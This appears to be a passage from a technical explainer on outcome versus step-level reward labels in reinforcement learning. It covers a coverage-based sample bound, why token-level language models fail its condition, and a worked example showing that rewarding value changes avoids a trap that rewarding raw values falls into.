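$|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers, which must include the true one. $C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a given situation and how often the data contain that action there. The amount of data needed with step labels depends on the same $C$, so using outcome labels increases it by at most a power of $H$. Even so, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many responses to keep the bound fixed.

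The proof works because different paths lead to the same situation. For example, a robot might be able to reach a doorway by several routes. If the learned rewards before the doorway were too high on one route and too low on another, no single set of rewards after it could make both totals correct. Accurate totals therefore require the errors on each side of the doorway to be nearly the same for every route. This also explains how the learner can predict a policy's total reward well without getting each step's reward right.

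Language models don't satisfy this condition when each token is an action, because the situation is the entire text so far and only one path leads to any given text. $C$ then becomes the ratio for whole responses, which can be huge. If the policy is 10% more likely than the source of the data to choose each of 300 tokens, the whole response is $1.1^{300}$, or about 2.6 trillion, times as likely under the policy. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of DPO. The theorem is more relevant to robots, or to reasoning that can be summarised in a compact state, than to ordinary text.

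Their second result applies more directly to reward design. It assumes that developers can sample continuations, and compares two rewards computed from another policy's success rate: the value reached after each action, and the change in value. Rewarding the change is safe whichever policy is used, because it is a form of potential-based shaping. Rewarding the value itself can mislead training. Suppose responses have two tokens and the prompt has a value of 0.5. Opening A can lead to a score of 1, but the other policy seldom produces the right ending, so the value after A is 0.2. Opening B always leads to a score of 0.8.

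| Response | Sum of values | Sum of changes | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with its best ending | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 | 0.8 |

A policy that maximises the sum of values chooses B and never reaches the best answer. This is a good reason to reward each token for how much it changes the value, rather than for the value itself, even if the value estimates are excellent.

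*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that a learner with only outcome labels needs more examples than one with step labels, because it has to search for the faulty step among $n$ candidates. The factor grows as $n/\ln n$, which would mean 6.7 times as many examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' result, since a gap of this size is well within the powers of $H$ they allow. The factor alone doesn't determine which labels to buy, because labeling each of 20 steps may cost more than labeling 6.7 final answers. *The Deterministic Horizon* recommends step labels only when a developer can verify that the steps aren't redundant, and treats outcome labels as equally efficient otherwise.
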